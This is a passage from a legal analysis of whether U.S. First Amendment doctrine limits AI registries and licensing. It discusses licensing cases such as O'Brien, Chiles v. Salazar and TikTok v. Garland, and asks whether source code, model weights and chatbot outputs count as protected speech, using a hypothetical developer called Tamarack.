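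Confidentiality helps most with trade secrets. Publishing a training recipe could destroy its commercial value, whereas an agency could study the recipe and keep it from competitors. The agency would have to honor any promise of confidentiality, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a pesticide maker's data could be a taking of property if the government had promised to protect it. Confidentiality also means that Tamarack does not have to repeat the state's views to its customers.

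Yet courts could be less likely to apply a lenient test if a report is kept secret. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a rule about commercial speech because the summaries could help people compare products, and Nguyen relied on the value of emissions figures to investors. Neither buyers nor investors would see a confidential filing, so a state might have to defend the filing requirement under the exacting scrutiny that applied to California's donor lists.

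### How risky each question is

These ratings are for a registry that covers only large commercial developers and does not require them to file before a release. The ratings are based mostly on Ninth Circuit decisions, which do not bind courts in New York or Washington, D.C.

| Question | Legal risk | Main reason | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and owners | Low | The agency needs a contact, and a large company has little anonymity to lose | Leave out individual engineers |
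| Computing operations | Low | This is a number about the company's own operations, like Scope 1 emissions | Define how to count them, and accept a range |
| Sources of training data | Medium | Bernal thought xAI might win, and detailed answers could expose trade secrets | Ask for a general summary and protect any secret details |
| Safety test results | Medium | A score is a fact, but the state's choice of test or label can imply a disputed conclusion | Ask for the method and score, without a state label |
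| Assessment of catastrophic risk | High | The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to predictions and judgments in *NetChoice* and *Sanchez* | Ask for the developer's existing safety policy and a record of incidents |

The rating for computing operations assumes that the form asks only about Tamarack's own work. If it also asked how much computation customers had used to modify the model, Tamarack would have to collect the figures from others or guess, and could compare the requirement to Scope 3 emissions reporting. The rating for training data could fall to low if the Ninth Circuit rules for California and accepts that the training data summaries are no more extensive than necessary.

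The safer version of the catastrophic-risk question relies on the *X Corp.* judges' suggestion that a state can require companies to disclose existing policies. That suggestion offers less support if the state first makes Tamarack write the policy and dictates the risks it must discuss. An incident record would require no prediction because it covers past events, though the law would still need to define "incident" precisely.

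A legally risky question can also endanger the rest of a form, as the dispute over separating Scope 3 from SB 253 shows. SB 253 has a severability clause, which says that the rest of the law should survive if a court strikes down one part. Legislators could make a similar clause in a registry law more useful by putting the risk assessment in its own section, with its own deadline and penalty. If Tamarack then persuaded a court to block the assessment, the agency could more easily keep collecting names and figures on computing.

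## When a license regulates an activity rather than speech

Surgeons, airlines, drug makers and nuclear reactor operators need an official's permission before they can work, but courts almost never treat their licenses as prior restraints. These licenses regulate physical activities. A surgeon talks to patients and a pilot talks to air traffic controllers, but the government licenses them because of what can go wrong in an operating room or in the air, so any burden on speech is incidental.

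In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a license requirement for doctors, reasoning that states had always demanded skill in occupations on which the public relies. Most courts ask only whether such a requirement has a rational basis, and an AI developer would have little hope of winning a challenge under that test. The developer would therefore argue that the requirement restricts expression, and the government would reply that it restricts a dangerous activity.

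### Conduct that carries a message

In March 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. A federal statute made it a crime to destroy a card knowingly, and O'Brien claimed that burning his was a form of speech. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed that the burning was partly expressive, and asked four questions:

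1. **Does the government have the constitutional power to regulate the activity?** Congress can raise armies, so it can run a draft and issue cards.
2. **Does the law further an important or substantial interest?** The card proved that a man had registered, helped officials reach him quickly and reminded him to report a new address.
3. **Is that interest unrelated to suppressing expression?** The draft system needed the cards to exist, whatever a man meant by destroying his.
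4. **Does the law restrict expression no more than the interest requires?** Warren could think of no narrower rule that would protect the cards as well. Later decisions relaxed this step, so the government usually need only show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the law.

The third question often decides the case. When Texas prosecuted a man for burning an American flag, it said it wanted to preserve the flag as a national symbol. That interest depended on the message of the burning, so in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989) the Court applied a much stricter test and Texas lost.

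O'Brien also argued that Congress had wanted to silence protesters, and some legislators had said as much. Warren refused to strike down an otherwise valid statute because of its sponsors' motives. The same reasoning would help the government defend a license that did not mention chatbots' politics, even if legislators had complained about those politics while voting for it.

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) goes further and places some laws outside the First Amendment altogether. An undercover deputy sheriff saw customers engaging in sexual acts at an adult bookstore near Buffalo, and several men there offered him sex for money. A New York public health law let courts order a one-year closure of any building used for prostitution. The state's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and found that closing the bookstore went too far. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 6–3, holding that *O'Brien*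 did not apply because the sexual activity expressed nothing.

Chief Justice Warren Burger recognized two situations in which a court should still apply First Amendment scrutiny. In one, the penalized conduct is itself significantly expressive, like burning a draft card. In the other, a law about something non-expressive inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, like a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added that the case would be different if officials had used the health law as a pretext for closing a bookstore they disliked.

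Under *Arcara*, a fire inspector could close Tamarack's data center because of faulty wiring, even if the closure delayed a new model by months. But state constitutions can give more protection. When *Arcara* returned to New York, the state's highest court again ruled for the bookstore, this time under the state constitution.

### Advice to a client and advice to the public

Some occupations consist almost entirely of words. Christopher Lowe was a registered investment adviser until 1981, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked his registration after he was convicted of several offenses, including stealing from a client. He kept publishing newsletters about stocks and gold, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the constitutional question. The federal statute exempted genuine publications of general and regular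 circulation, and Justice John Paul Stevens read the exemption to cover newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice.

Justice Byron White, joined by two other justices, thought that the statute did cover Lowe but that applying it to his newsletters violated the First Amendment. He proposed a test that courts still discuss. Under that test, a person who personally handles a client's affairs and exercises judgment about that client's circumstances is practicing a profession, and the state can require a license. Without that personal relationship, a license requirement restricts publishing.

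White's test is hard to apply to a chatbot. Tamarack does not know its users and sells them all the same model, just as Lowe sold all his subscribers the same newsletter. But the chatbot may ask a user about her debts and then recommend what to do about them, which looks much more like personal advice.

### Maps, pets and debt forms

In *NIFLA*, the 2018 pregnancy center case, the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a category with less protection, but left states free to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Three federal appeals courts have since tried to distinguish speech from conduct, each in a different way.

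Michael Jones, a self-taught drone photographer in North Carolina, wanted to sell aerial maps. Software can combine overlapping photographs into one image that customers can use to measure distances and volumes. The state's licensing board told him that selling measurable maps was land surveying. A person with only a high school education must have at least seven years of supervised experience and pass two exams to get a surveyor's license.

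Judge James Wynn (2024), in *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, upheld the requirement for a unanimous panel of the Fourth Circuit. He considered three factors, which he did not regard as a complete list:

- whether the work has economic, legal, health or safety consequences
- whether the speech takes place in a traditionally public place, such as a street
- whether the law seems to suppress unpopular or dissenting views

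All three suggested that the license regulated conduct. A small error in a map can be expensive, and Wynn cited a Massachusetts case in which a court ordered the removal of part of a condominium that crossed a boundary by 13.2 inches. Jones would have sold his maps privately, and the maps expressed no dissent. The same court had struck down Charleston's license for tour guides in 2020, because guides speak on public streets and their mistakes do not have such consequences.

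Wynn then applied a relaxed form of intermediate scrutiny. The usual form requires evidence that the government seriously tried less intrusive methods before it restricted speech. Under the relaxed form, the state needs a substantial interest and a rule "sufficiently drawn" to protect it, and judges may rely on common sense. Wynn conceded that a disclaimer on the maps might have been enough, but did not require North Carolina to use one instead. The relaxed form was still more demanding than the rational-basis review that several other appeals courts were using.

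The Fifth Circuit focused on what the regulated person does. Ronald Hines, a retired and disabled veterinarian in Texas, answered pet owners' questions by email, often for free. He had a license, but Texas did not let veterinarians treat an animal they had not examined or visited in person. The state put him on probation for a year, fined him $500 and made him retake part of the licensing exam, although nobody had complained that his advice harmed an animal.

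In *Hines v. Pardue*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that the law regulated speech if communicating a message triggered it in Hines's case, even if it mostly regulated conduct when applied to other veterinarians. Hines met this test because he only sent emails. The rule failed intermediate scrutiny, so the judges did not need to apply a stricter test. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Telehealth Veterinarian Wins Speech Suit Over Emailed Care* (2024) quotes Willett's finding that Texas had not shown that the harms it feared "are real". Texas also let doctors treat human patients remotely without examining them first, which made the rule for animals harder to justify.

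Jones might well have done better in the Fifth Circuit, where he could have argued that selling a map communicates information about land. But Hines did not challenge the license requirement itself, and his victory does not establish that untrained people may give veterinary advice.

*Upsolve* did involve people without a license. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers such as John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to help New Yorkers whose creditors were suing them. Such cases make up about a quarter of the lawsuits in the state's courts, and in 70% to 90% of them the defendant never appears and loses automatically. New York offers a one-page check-box form, but some of the boxes refer to doctrines such as laches (unreasonable delay in bringing a claim). State law allows only lawyers to give legal advice to a particular client.

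In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit held that the law regulated speech, because the volunteers would only give advice and would not draft pleadings or appear in court. But it also held that the law was content-neutral. The Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025) explains that the ban applies whether the advice concerns debt collection or personal injury. The court therefore told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny and lifted an order that had protected Upsolve. On March 6, 2026, the trial court dismissed the case, concluding in a passage reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy that the plaintiffs had no First Amendment right to carry out their plan.

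The libertarian Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* criticizes the Second Circuit's finding that New York's law is content neutral. The court reasoned that the state regulates the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of advice and not its content, which Cato calls a distinction without a difference. Cato has a point, since an official must know what Udo-Okon said to a parishioner before deciding whether it was legal advice. But the law does not favor any answer to a legal question, and Udo-Okon remains free to discuss debt law in a sermon or a newspaper.

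### What *Chiles v. Salazar* changed

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected one common argument for treating speech as conduct. Colorado prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, wanted to help minors who asked for such a change. The lower courts held that the law regulated a medical treatment and affected speech only incidentally, so they asked only whether it was rational. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 on March 31.

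Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a court must look at what the law does in the case before it, even if the law mostly regulates conduct elsewhere. Chiles did not dispute that Colorado could ban electric shocks, but as applied to her the law restricted only speech. It also favored one viewpoint, because she could help a client accept a gay identity but not try to change it. The Court sent the case back for strict scrutiny, and SCOTUSblog reported that the Court had strongly hinted the ban would fail.

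Gorsuch described two situations in which a restriction on speech is incidental. The first is speech closely bound up with separately illegal conduct, as when someone offers to sell contraband. The second is expressive conduct that the state restricts for reasons unrelated to its message. For example, a ban on outdoor fires can apply to someone who burns a flag in protest. This second situation is the one covered by *O'Brien*'s third question.

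*Chiles* does not abolish professional licenses. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, and that a state's interest in qualifications does not automatically let it dictate a professional's point of view. A state can therefore still argue strongly for requiring therapists to have a degree and pass an exam, but it will find it much harder to justify telling qualified therapists which opinions to express. The ruling does not settle whether a state may require a license for work that consists only of talking. Gorsuch noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates from 1976, too recent to establish a historical tradition.

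Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought that a law that addressed a subject without taking a side would raise a harder question. She suggested that strict scrutiny might be unnecessary if there were no realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas, which could be true of many ordinary rules of medical practice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*, feared that therapies using only speech might become "effectively unregulatable". Gorsuch had pointed out that malpractice suits require proof of injury, but a critical essay on SCOTUSblog replies that a state should be able to prevent harm without waiting for a lawsuit.

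The decision weakens Wynn's approach more than Willett's. Wynn would have counted therapy's obvious health consequences as a reason to treat it as conduct, yet Chiles won. Willett and Gorsuch both asked whether the law applied to speech in the particular case, and both relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups. On April 20, the Supreme Court nevertheless refused to hear Jones's appeal, according to Law360's *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Andrew Ritter*. A refusal is not a ruling on the merits, so *Ritter* still binds the Fourth Circuit's trial courts unless they conclude that *Chiles* has displaced its reasoning.

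*Upsolve* is less certain. In a brief filed before *Chiles* was decided, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, argued that the two cases probably depended on the same issue (MI 2026). New York could answer that Colorado favored one opinion over another, whereas New York's rule depends only on whether the adviser is a lawyer. The technology trade group NetChoice says that the "labeling game" is over for states that defend restrictions on online speech as rules about conduct. Calling a restriction a rule about conduct will no longer be enough, but a state can still show that its reasons for the rule have nothing to do with what anyone says.

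### How the TikTok law survived

The Supreme Court accepted such an argument in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), which upheld a law that could have closed a platform for expression with about 170 million American users. Chinese law required TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, to cooperate with the Chinese government's intelligence work. In 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it and the president determined that the sale would end Chinese control.

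TikTok argued that the law burdened its speech and its users' speech. The government could answer, as in *Arcara*, that corporate ownership is not expression, but a ban would also have affected expression on a very large scale. The Court said that it had no clear framework for laws of this kind and assumed that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because Congress could justify the law without referring to what anyone posted. The government wanted to stop China from collecting sensitive data that China could use to track federal employees, blackmail people or spy on companies.

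TikTok argued that China was unlikely to obtain the data in this way and that many other companies collected similar information. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's informed predictions about national security, and held that Congress could address one serious threat without dealing with every similar one. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law does not fail merely because a judge can imagine a less restrictive alternative. TikTok had offered to store data in the United States under outside supervision, but the Court allowed Congress to doubt that this would work.

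Congress also feared that China could secretly change what Americans saw on TikTok. This second reason was legally riskier because it concerned content. The Court did not rule on whether that fear could justify the law, because it found enough evidence that Congress would have passed the law because of its concerns about data alone. Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would also survive strict scrutiny.

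A government defending an AI license would argue that the Court was willing to act on a predicted harm. The developer would stress that the justices called their holding narrow and tied it to control by a foreign adversary. An American company without such an owner has full First Amendment rights. A state legislature would also have a weaker claim to deference, since foreign affairs and national defense are mainly federal responsibilities.

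### Two ways to trigger an AI license

Suppose a state is considering two licensing bills, and a court assumes that releasing a model is at least partly speech. The first bill would require a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or for a smaller model that can break into secure computer networks on its own. An official would check whether the developer had secured its servers and restricted access to the model's dangerous abilities. The second bill would require a license for any model that produces "misinformation or extremist material", and an official would decide whether the model's answers were acceptable.

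The second bill would very probably fail. To identify misinformation, an official must decide which claims are true and often take sides in a political dispute. The bill would therefore need to pass strict scrutiny, and the *Freedman* safeguards would apply because the official would be judging the material itself. A narrower rule on instructions for making nerve agents would have a better chance, although it would also refer to content. In *Holder* the Court applied demanding scrutiny to the ban on advising terrorist groups and still upheld it, mainly because of the government's evidence about the danger.

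Tamarack would find the first bill harder to challenge. Under *O'Brien*, a state has the power to protect public safety, and preventing attacks on hospitals or power grids is a substantial interest. A computing threshold looks as neutral here as it does in a registration law, and a network intrusion does damage whatever opinions the model expresses. If the court agreed that the law was content-neutral, it would apply intermediate scrutiny and be more likely to use the relaxed licensing rules from *Littleton* or *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, though the bill would still need definite standards and a deadline.

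The state might try to avoid even the *O'Brien* test by comparing training to running a factory. Training a large model uses buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a license to train would look more industrial than a license to release. But a bill limited to general-purpose language models would mostly cover businesses whose products generate text. Tamarack could argue that the bill singles out expression, as the tax on ink and paper did, and the Court's assumption in *TikTok* would help that argument.

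*O'Brien*'s fourth question is the hardest part of the defense because the most neutral trigger, a computing threshold, is not the most accurate. It covers harmless models and misses some dangerous ones, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini shows. After *TikTok*, courts would probably accept a threshold that misses a few dangerous models, but delaying many harmless ones burdens speech without making anyone safer. A capability test could reduce that burden by letting models that pass it be released quickly, but it is less neutral because it has to examine what a model can produce.

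| Trigger | What the official examines | Strength for the state | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | Computing records | Does not depend on any answer | Covers harmless models |
| Acting without human help | Whether the model breaks into a test network | Measures an act and its effect | The model acts by writing commands and code |
| Help with a physical task | Whether people using the model succeed more often | Measures a result in the physical world | The help consists of information |
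| Answers on a dangerous subject | The text, graded by experts | Cheap, and closely related to the danger | Refers to content |
| Harmful or false opinions | The text, judged for its views | Almost none | Takes sides |

### Does a capability test examine words?

A developer's best objection to the first bill is that "capability" may be another label of the kind that *Chiles* rejected. Evaluators often ask a language model questions and have experts grade the answers to find out whether it could help somebody make a pathogen. The model would then need a license because of information it communicated. Willett's test supports the objection, since the model's words would trigger the law. In *Holder*, too, the government said it was regulating conduct, but liability depended on whether the advice drew on specialized knowledge, and the Court treated the law as a regulation of speech.

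This objection is weaker against a test of what the model does. When a model breaks into a test server, the server is compromised even if no one reads the model's output. The state can plausibly compare such a test to a crash test for cars.

An uplift study is harder to classify. It compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary resources such as the internet. If more people in the group using the model complete a laboratory task, the study has measured a physical result. But the model produced that result by telling people something, and a recipe for a pathogen is dangerous because a reader can understand and use it. A court could say that the state wants to prevent the disease and is indifferent to the message, or equally that it wants to prevent the disease by suppressing the message, in which case *O'Brien* would not apply.

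Neither of the routes Gorsuch left open fits this case well. Courts have usually required a close connection between the speech and a particular crime, and a model's answer to a biology student's question has no such connection. Kagan's concurrence helps the state more, because a rule about pathogen protocols favors no side in a public debate and officials would have little reason to use it against their critics. But only two justices signed that opinion, and under the majority's general rule, restrictions based on subject matter receive strict scrutiny.

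A license's conditions matter as well as its trigger. If an uplift study shows that a model is dangerously capable, an agency could require Tamarack to protect the weights from theft and verify the identity of customers who want to use the model for advanced biology. The agency could defend the theft protection as ordinary security, but the identity checks would limit who could get certain answers. If the agency ordered Tamarack to train the model to refuse certain questions, it would be controlling the content of the model's answers. That order would be open to a First Amendment challenge even if the license had a neutral trigger based on computing power.

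## Whether code, model weights and outputs are protected speech

The comparison of the two licensing bills assumed that releasing a model is at least partly speech. If a court rejected that assumption, Tamarack would lose most of its First Amendment case. A state could license releases much as it licenses surgeons, without the *Freedman* safeguards, and could require registration before release without conflicting with *Thomas v. Collins*. If the court accepted the assumption, Tamarack could challenge a vague licensing law on its face without first applying for a license. The Supreme Court has not decided the question for AI models, so both sides argue mostly from older cases about software.

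In those cases, a court first decides whether the First Amendment covers the activity, and only then whether the law goes too far. A speaker can win on the first question and still lose the case, as a man who published software for unlocking DVDs did in 2001.

The answer may also differ from one part of an AI system to another. A rule could apply to any of these:

- training
- source code, the instructions that programmers write to train or run a model
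- weights
- hosted access
- outputs, such as text or images
- research papers about any of the above

If Tamarack needed a license to publish weights, it could still publish a paper about them without one. An order to make a hosted chatbot refuse certain questions would control its outputs but not its source code. Many arguments about whether "AI is speech" go wrong because they apply a case about one of these things to another.

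### A license to publish encryption code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper and in source code, and later translated the code almost line by line into English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish any of this. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license for all three. After he sued, the department said in June 1995 that he could publish the paper freely.

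In December 1996 President Bill Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department, whose rules were not much less restrictive. Posting encryption software on a website counted as exporting it if people abroad could download it. An author could print source code in a book without a license but needed one to distribute the same text on a floppy disk. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. An internal appeal had to end "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the result.

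In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher readily found that they gave officials unbridled discretion and allowed unlimited delay. The harder question was whether source code was close enough to expression, as *Lakewood* requires, for the prior restraint cases to apply.

She concluded that it was, at least in cryptography. People can read source code, but a computer cannot use it until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the machine's own instructions. Cryptographers testified that they use source code to state a method precisely and let colleagues test it, much as mathematicians use equations, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Snuffle's code took up fewer than four printed pages and omitted a component that it needed to encrypt anything.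 The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce data to a short fixed-length result, and Bernstein also wanted to make the political point that anyone could build encryption from hash functions.

The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher answered that code does not lose all constitutional protection just because it is slightly functional. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this should not let the government license speech. She also refused to treat the export rules like a law on building permits, because officials regularly reviewed scientific writing under the export rules and some people in the field were already censoring themselves.

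Her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she expressed no opinion on object code. Judge Myron Bright joined her but agreed with the dissent that encryption code also has a function that the First Amendment does not protect. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but he would not have struck them down for everyone. Nelson's argument is a problem for AI developers, since far more people want to run a language model than to study its weights.

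*Bernstein* is no longer binding. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, but that panel never ruled. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reports that the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have continued to cite the opinion for its reasoning. The opinion's criticism of the license would also apply to an AI statute that let officials refuse any release they considered inconsistent with public safety, if the release counted as expression.

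### Protecting code while regulating what it does

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export the first chapter of his textbook in print but said an electronic copy would need a license if it contained the controlled software, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). The trial judge upheld the rules, reasoning that people overwhelmingly export encryption code for its function, not to communicate ideas.

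The Sixth Circuit reversed. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate with one another. Fletcher had relied on evidence about how cryptographers use code. The judges in *Junger* thought it was enough that programmers can use source code to exchange ideas, so they extended protection to all of it. They took its function into account by choosing intermediate scrutiny, the level applied in *O'Brien*. They did not strike down the license. Because the government had amended its rules, they told the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still bring a facial challenge.

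The law professor Orin Kerr objected that this reasoning would protect almost anything, because every object is a good way to communicate about itself. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to explain how it works, but that does not make selling padlocks speech. The objection is strong against *Junger* but weaker against *Bernstein*, where scientists showed that they actually communicated in source code.

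Eric Corley posted a program online that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids trafficking in such tools. In the Second Circuit's *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the judges considered who receives the code:

- A computer. Commands that only a machine receives are never protected speech.
- Someone who runs the program. This may be protected if the program engages the user's mind, but clicking a button to start it is not enough.
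- Another programmer. Both source and object code count as speech here, because a trained person can learn from them.

The First Amendment applied to Corley's posting because other programmers could learn from it, but he still lost under intermediate scrutiny. The statute covered his program because the program could make a computer unlock a DVD, and the court held that this capability was not speech.

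The rule about computers came from *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which a company sold software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. The company encouraged customers to follow the signals mechanically, and the court allowed the government to require it to register as a trading adviser. An AI agent that places trades or enters commands on its own could fall under the same rule, because a machine receives its output and acts on it. A chatbot that explains an investment is harder to treat that way, because the customer reads the answer and decides what to do.

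### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. The State Department used its arms export rules against the company in 2013 and settled the resulting lawsuit in 2018. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal post, describes the letter that New Jersey's attorney general then sent telling the company to stop. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give code for printing a gun to anyone in the state who was not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer.

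The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, spent much of the next few years disputing whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) finally addressed the speech claim on February 12. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but that a court may not assume it does. The person claiming protection must show that the use of the code that the law burdens involves expressing or communicating ideas. Krause listed five considerations:

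1. the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
2. how people use it in context
3. who is communicating through it, and with whom
4. whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or do both
5. what it communicates, if anything

She rejected the comparison between code and musical scores because playing and composing music are always expressive, whereas some code only performs a task. She also denied that all information is speech, citing decisions that treat aeronautical charts as technical tools like a compass. She pointed out that a right to distribute any code would cast doubt on laws against computer viruses and ransomware.

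Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not include enough facts. The complaint listed file formats but did not make clear which files a person could use to program a printer, or what ideas they communicated. Some of the files were ordinary text about federal gun laws, which New Jersey had not restricted. The company asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had offered it a chance to add details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether the gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were.

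The Third Circuit refused on April 10 to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or requires further signs of expressiveness. They filed the petition on August 10, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Even if the Court took the case and ruled for them, a developer of AI models might still have to show that weights are "communicative".

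For now, federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania must follow Krause's approach. If Tamarack challenged a licensing law there, it would have to describe what it was releasing, who would use it and what those people would learn from it. Citing *Bernstein* and saying that code is speech would not be enough.

### Do weights communicate anything?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that distributing weights is generally not speech. He thinks code deserves protection when people use it as they use other kinds of language, and that people do not use weights this way. Someone with basic training can read the source code for a small model, but even an expert cannot tell what its weights mean by looking at them, and a large model has billions. People mainly use weights to make a computer process a request, so he considers them closer to object code than to source code.

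He anticipates the reply that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which most people also can't read. He argues that even if the First Amendment protects such data, developers mostly distribute weights to make computers do something, not to describe the world. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion and classify the release of weights as conduct.

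Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. If someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, the *O'Brien* test would apply. A restriction on weights could also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He compares this to banning a video game, whose players have a constitutional interest in the game even if its object code is not speech. But most people use models through hosted services, so a limit on publishing weights would usually leave them with access.

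Krause's five considerations mostly support his view. Weights are strings of numbers, people load them into machines, and their usual purpose is to run a model. A developer could best respond with the kind of evidence that won *Bernstein*. Some researchers study weights to work out how models store information and reach their answers, and a laboratory may publish weights so that others can check the claims in its paper. *Corley* would help too, since it covered object code that only a few people could understand. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with two other law professors, says that leading experts needed months to begin to understand one medium-sized model. It treats this as proof that humans cannot read weights. A developer could answer that experts are learning to read them, and that reading source code also takes training.

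This evidence would be strongest for a release aimed at researchers. If Tamarack published weights mainly so that companies could run its model more cheaply, a few scientists' interest in them would not make the whole release scientific communication. As in Kerr's padlock example, people learn a great deal from taking a machine apart, but that does not make the machine a message.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, treats the weights of a language model as data, separate from the algorithms that use them to produce an answer. The data represent a huge collection of human speech that developers have selected and weighted. Courts protect editors who compile other people's words, so he thinks they should protect the weights too, and should apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or distribution of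 language models. He claims less for a model of protein folding, which he assumes has only the protection given to scientific data.

Paradis argues that being unreadable does not disqualify model weights from First Amendment protection. Nobody can read the marks on a compact disc either, but the First Amendment still protects the song. He also argues that a model carries a point of view, since one trained on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts.

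The compact disc is an imperfect comparison, because a player reproduces a recorded song, while a model usually generates text that nobody has written before. Paradis concedes that weights transform the original speech far more than ordinary compression does, but sees no reason in existing law for this to matter. After *Defense Distributed*, that difference may matter in the Third Circuit, where judges have to ask what the code communicates and to whom. His division between data and algorithms also fits poorly with *Bernstein*. He would usually apply strict scrutiny to weights and only intermediate scrutiny to algorithms, although people can read an algorithm's source code but not a model's weights.

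His argument is more convincing when a developer has built a model to express something. The graduate student who trains a small model to criticize her government chooses the training material for its message, somewhat as the editor of an anthology does. Tamarack trained its model on as much text as it could get, so that customers could use it for tax returns, poetry and computer repairs. It also made editorial choices, but a law based on the number of computing operations would restrict almost none of them. A court could therefore protect the student without accepting that every large model is pure speech.

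### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Outputs seem to have an easier claim than weights because they are usually words or pictures that people can understand. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, argues that they still lack a speaker with First Amendment rights. He considers the possible candidates in turn:

- The developer does not write the answers and cannot predict most of them. Many concern subjects its engineers know nothing about or express opinions they would reject. Salib compares developers to parents, who do not speak through their children.
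- The user asks for something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's reply would be.
- The AI system has no constitutional rights of its own.
- A company's speech rights derive from those of the people behind it. If none of them is speaking, the company isn't either.

Salib still thinks the First Amendment gives outputs some protection, because people have a right to listen and because they use AI to draft and edit their own speech. But he thinks laws affecting listening or tools for speech should face intermediate scrutiny or less, which would leave legislators considerable room for safety rules.

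In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) disputes both parts of this. He starts with the listener and says that the source of the words does not matter. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee sent a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for an obscene book unless he knew what was in it. A bookseller responsible for every page would stock fewer books, and the public would have less to read. Barthold fears the same result if the law makes developers answer for everything their models produce.

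*Lamont* is a good answer to the claim that speech needs a speaker with American constitutional rights, since the Court relied on the rights of the American addressee. The case also bears on registration, because the addressee had to identify himself to the government before he could read what he wanted. A law that made people register before asking a chatbot about politics would have a similar problem, though one that registered only the chatbot's developer would not.

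The case is less helpful against a safety rule unrelated to ideas. Congress had singled out communist propaganda, and a human author had written it. Salib can accept the right to listen and still argue that a neutral limit on dangerous capabilities affects that right only indirectly. Barthold has to show that the right to listen requires strict scrutiny of such limits, and the cases he cites do not clearly establish that.

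Barthold also argues that developers act as editors. They choose the training data, set the goals for later training and decide what the model should refuse to do. In 2024 Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, including Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google. Barthold takes this as evidence that people thought the pictures reflected the company's choices.

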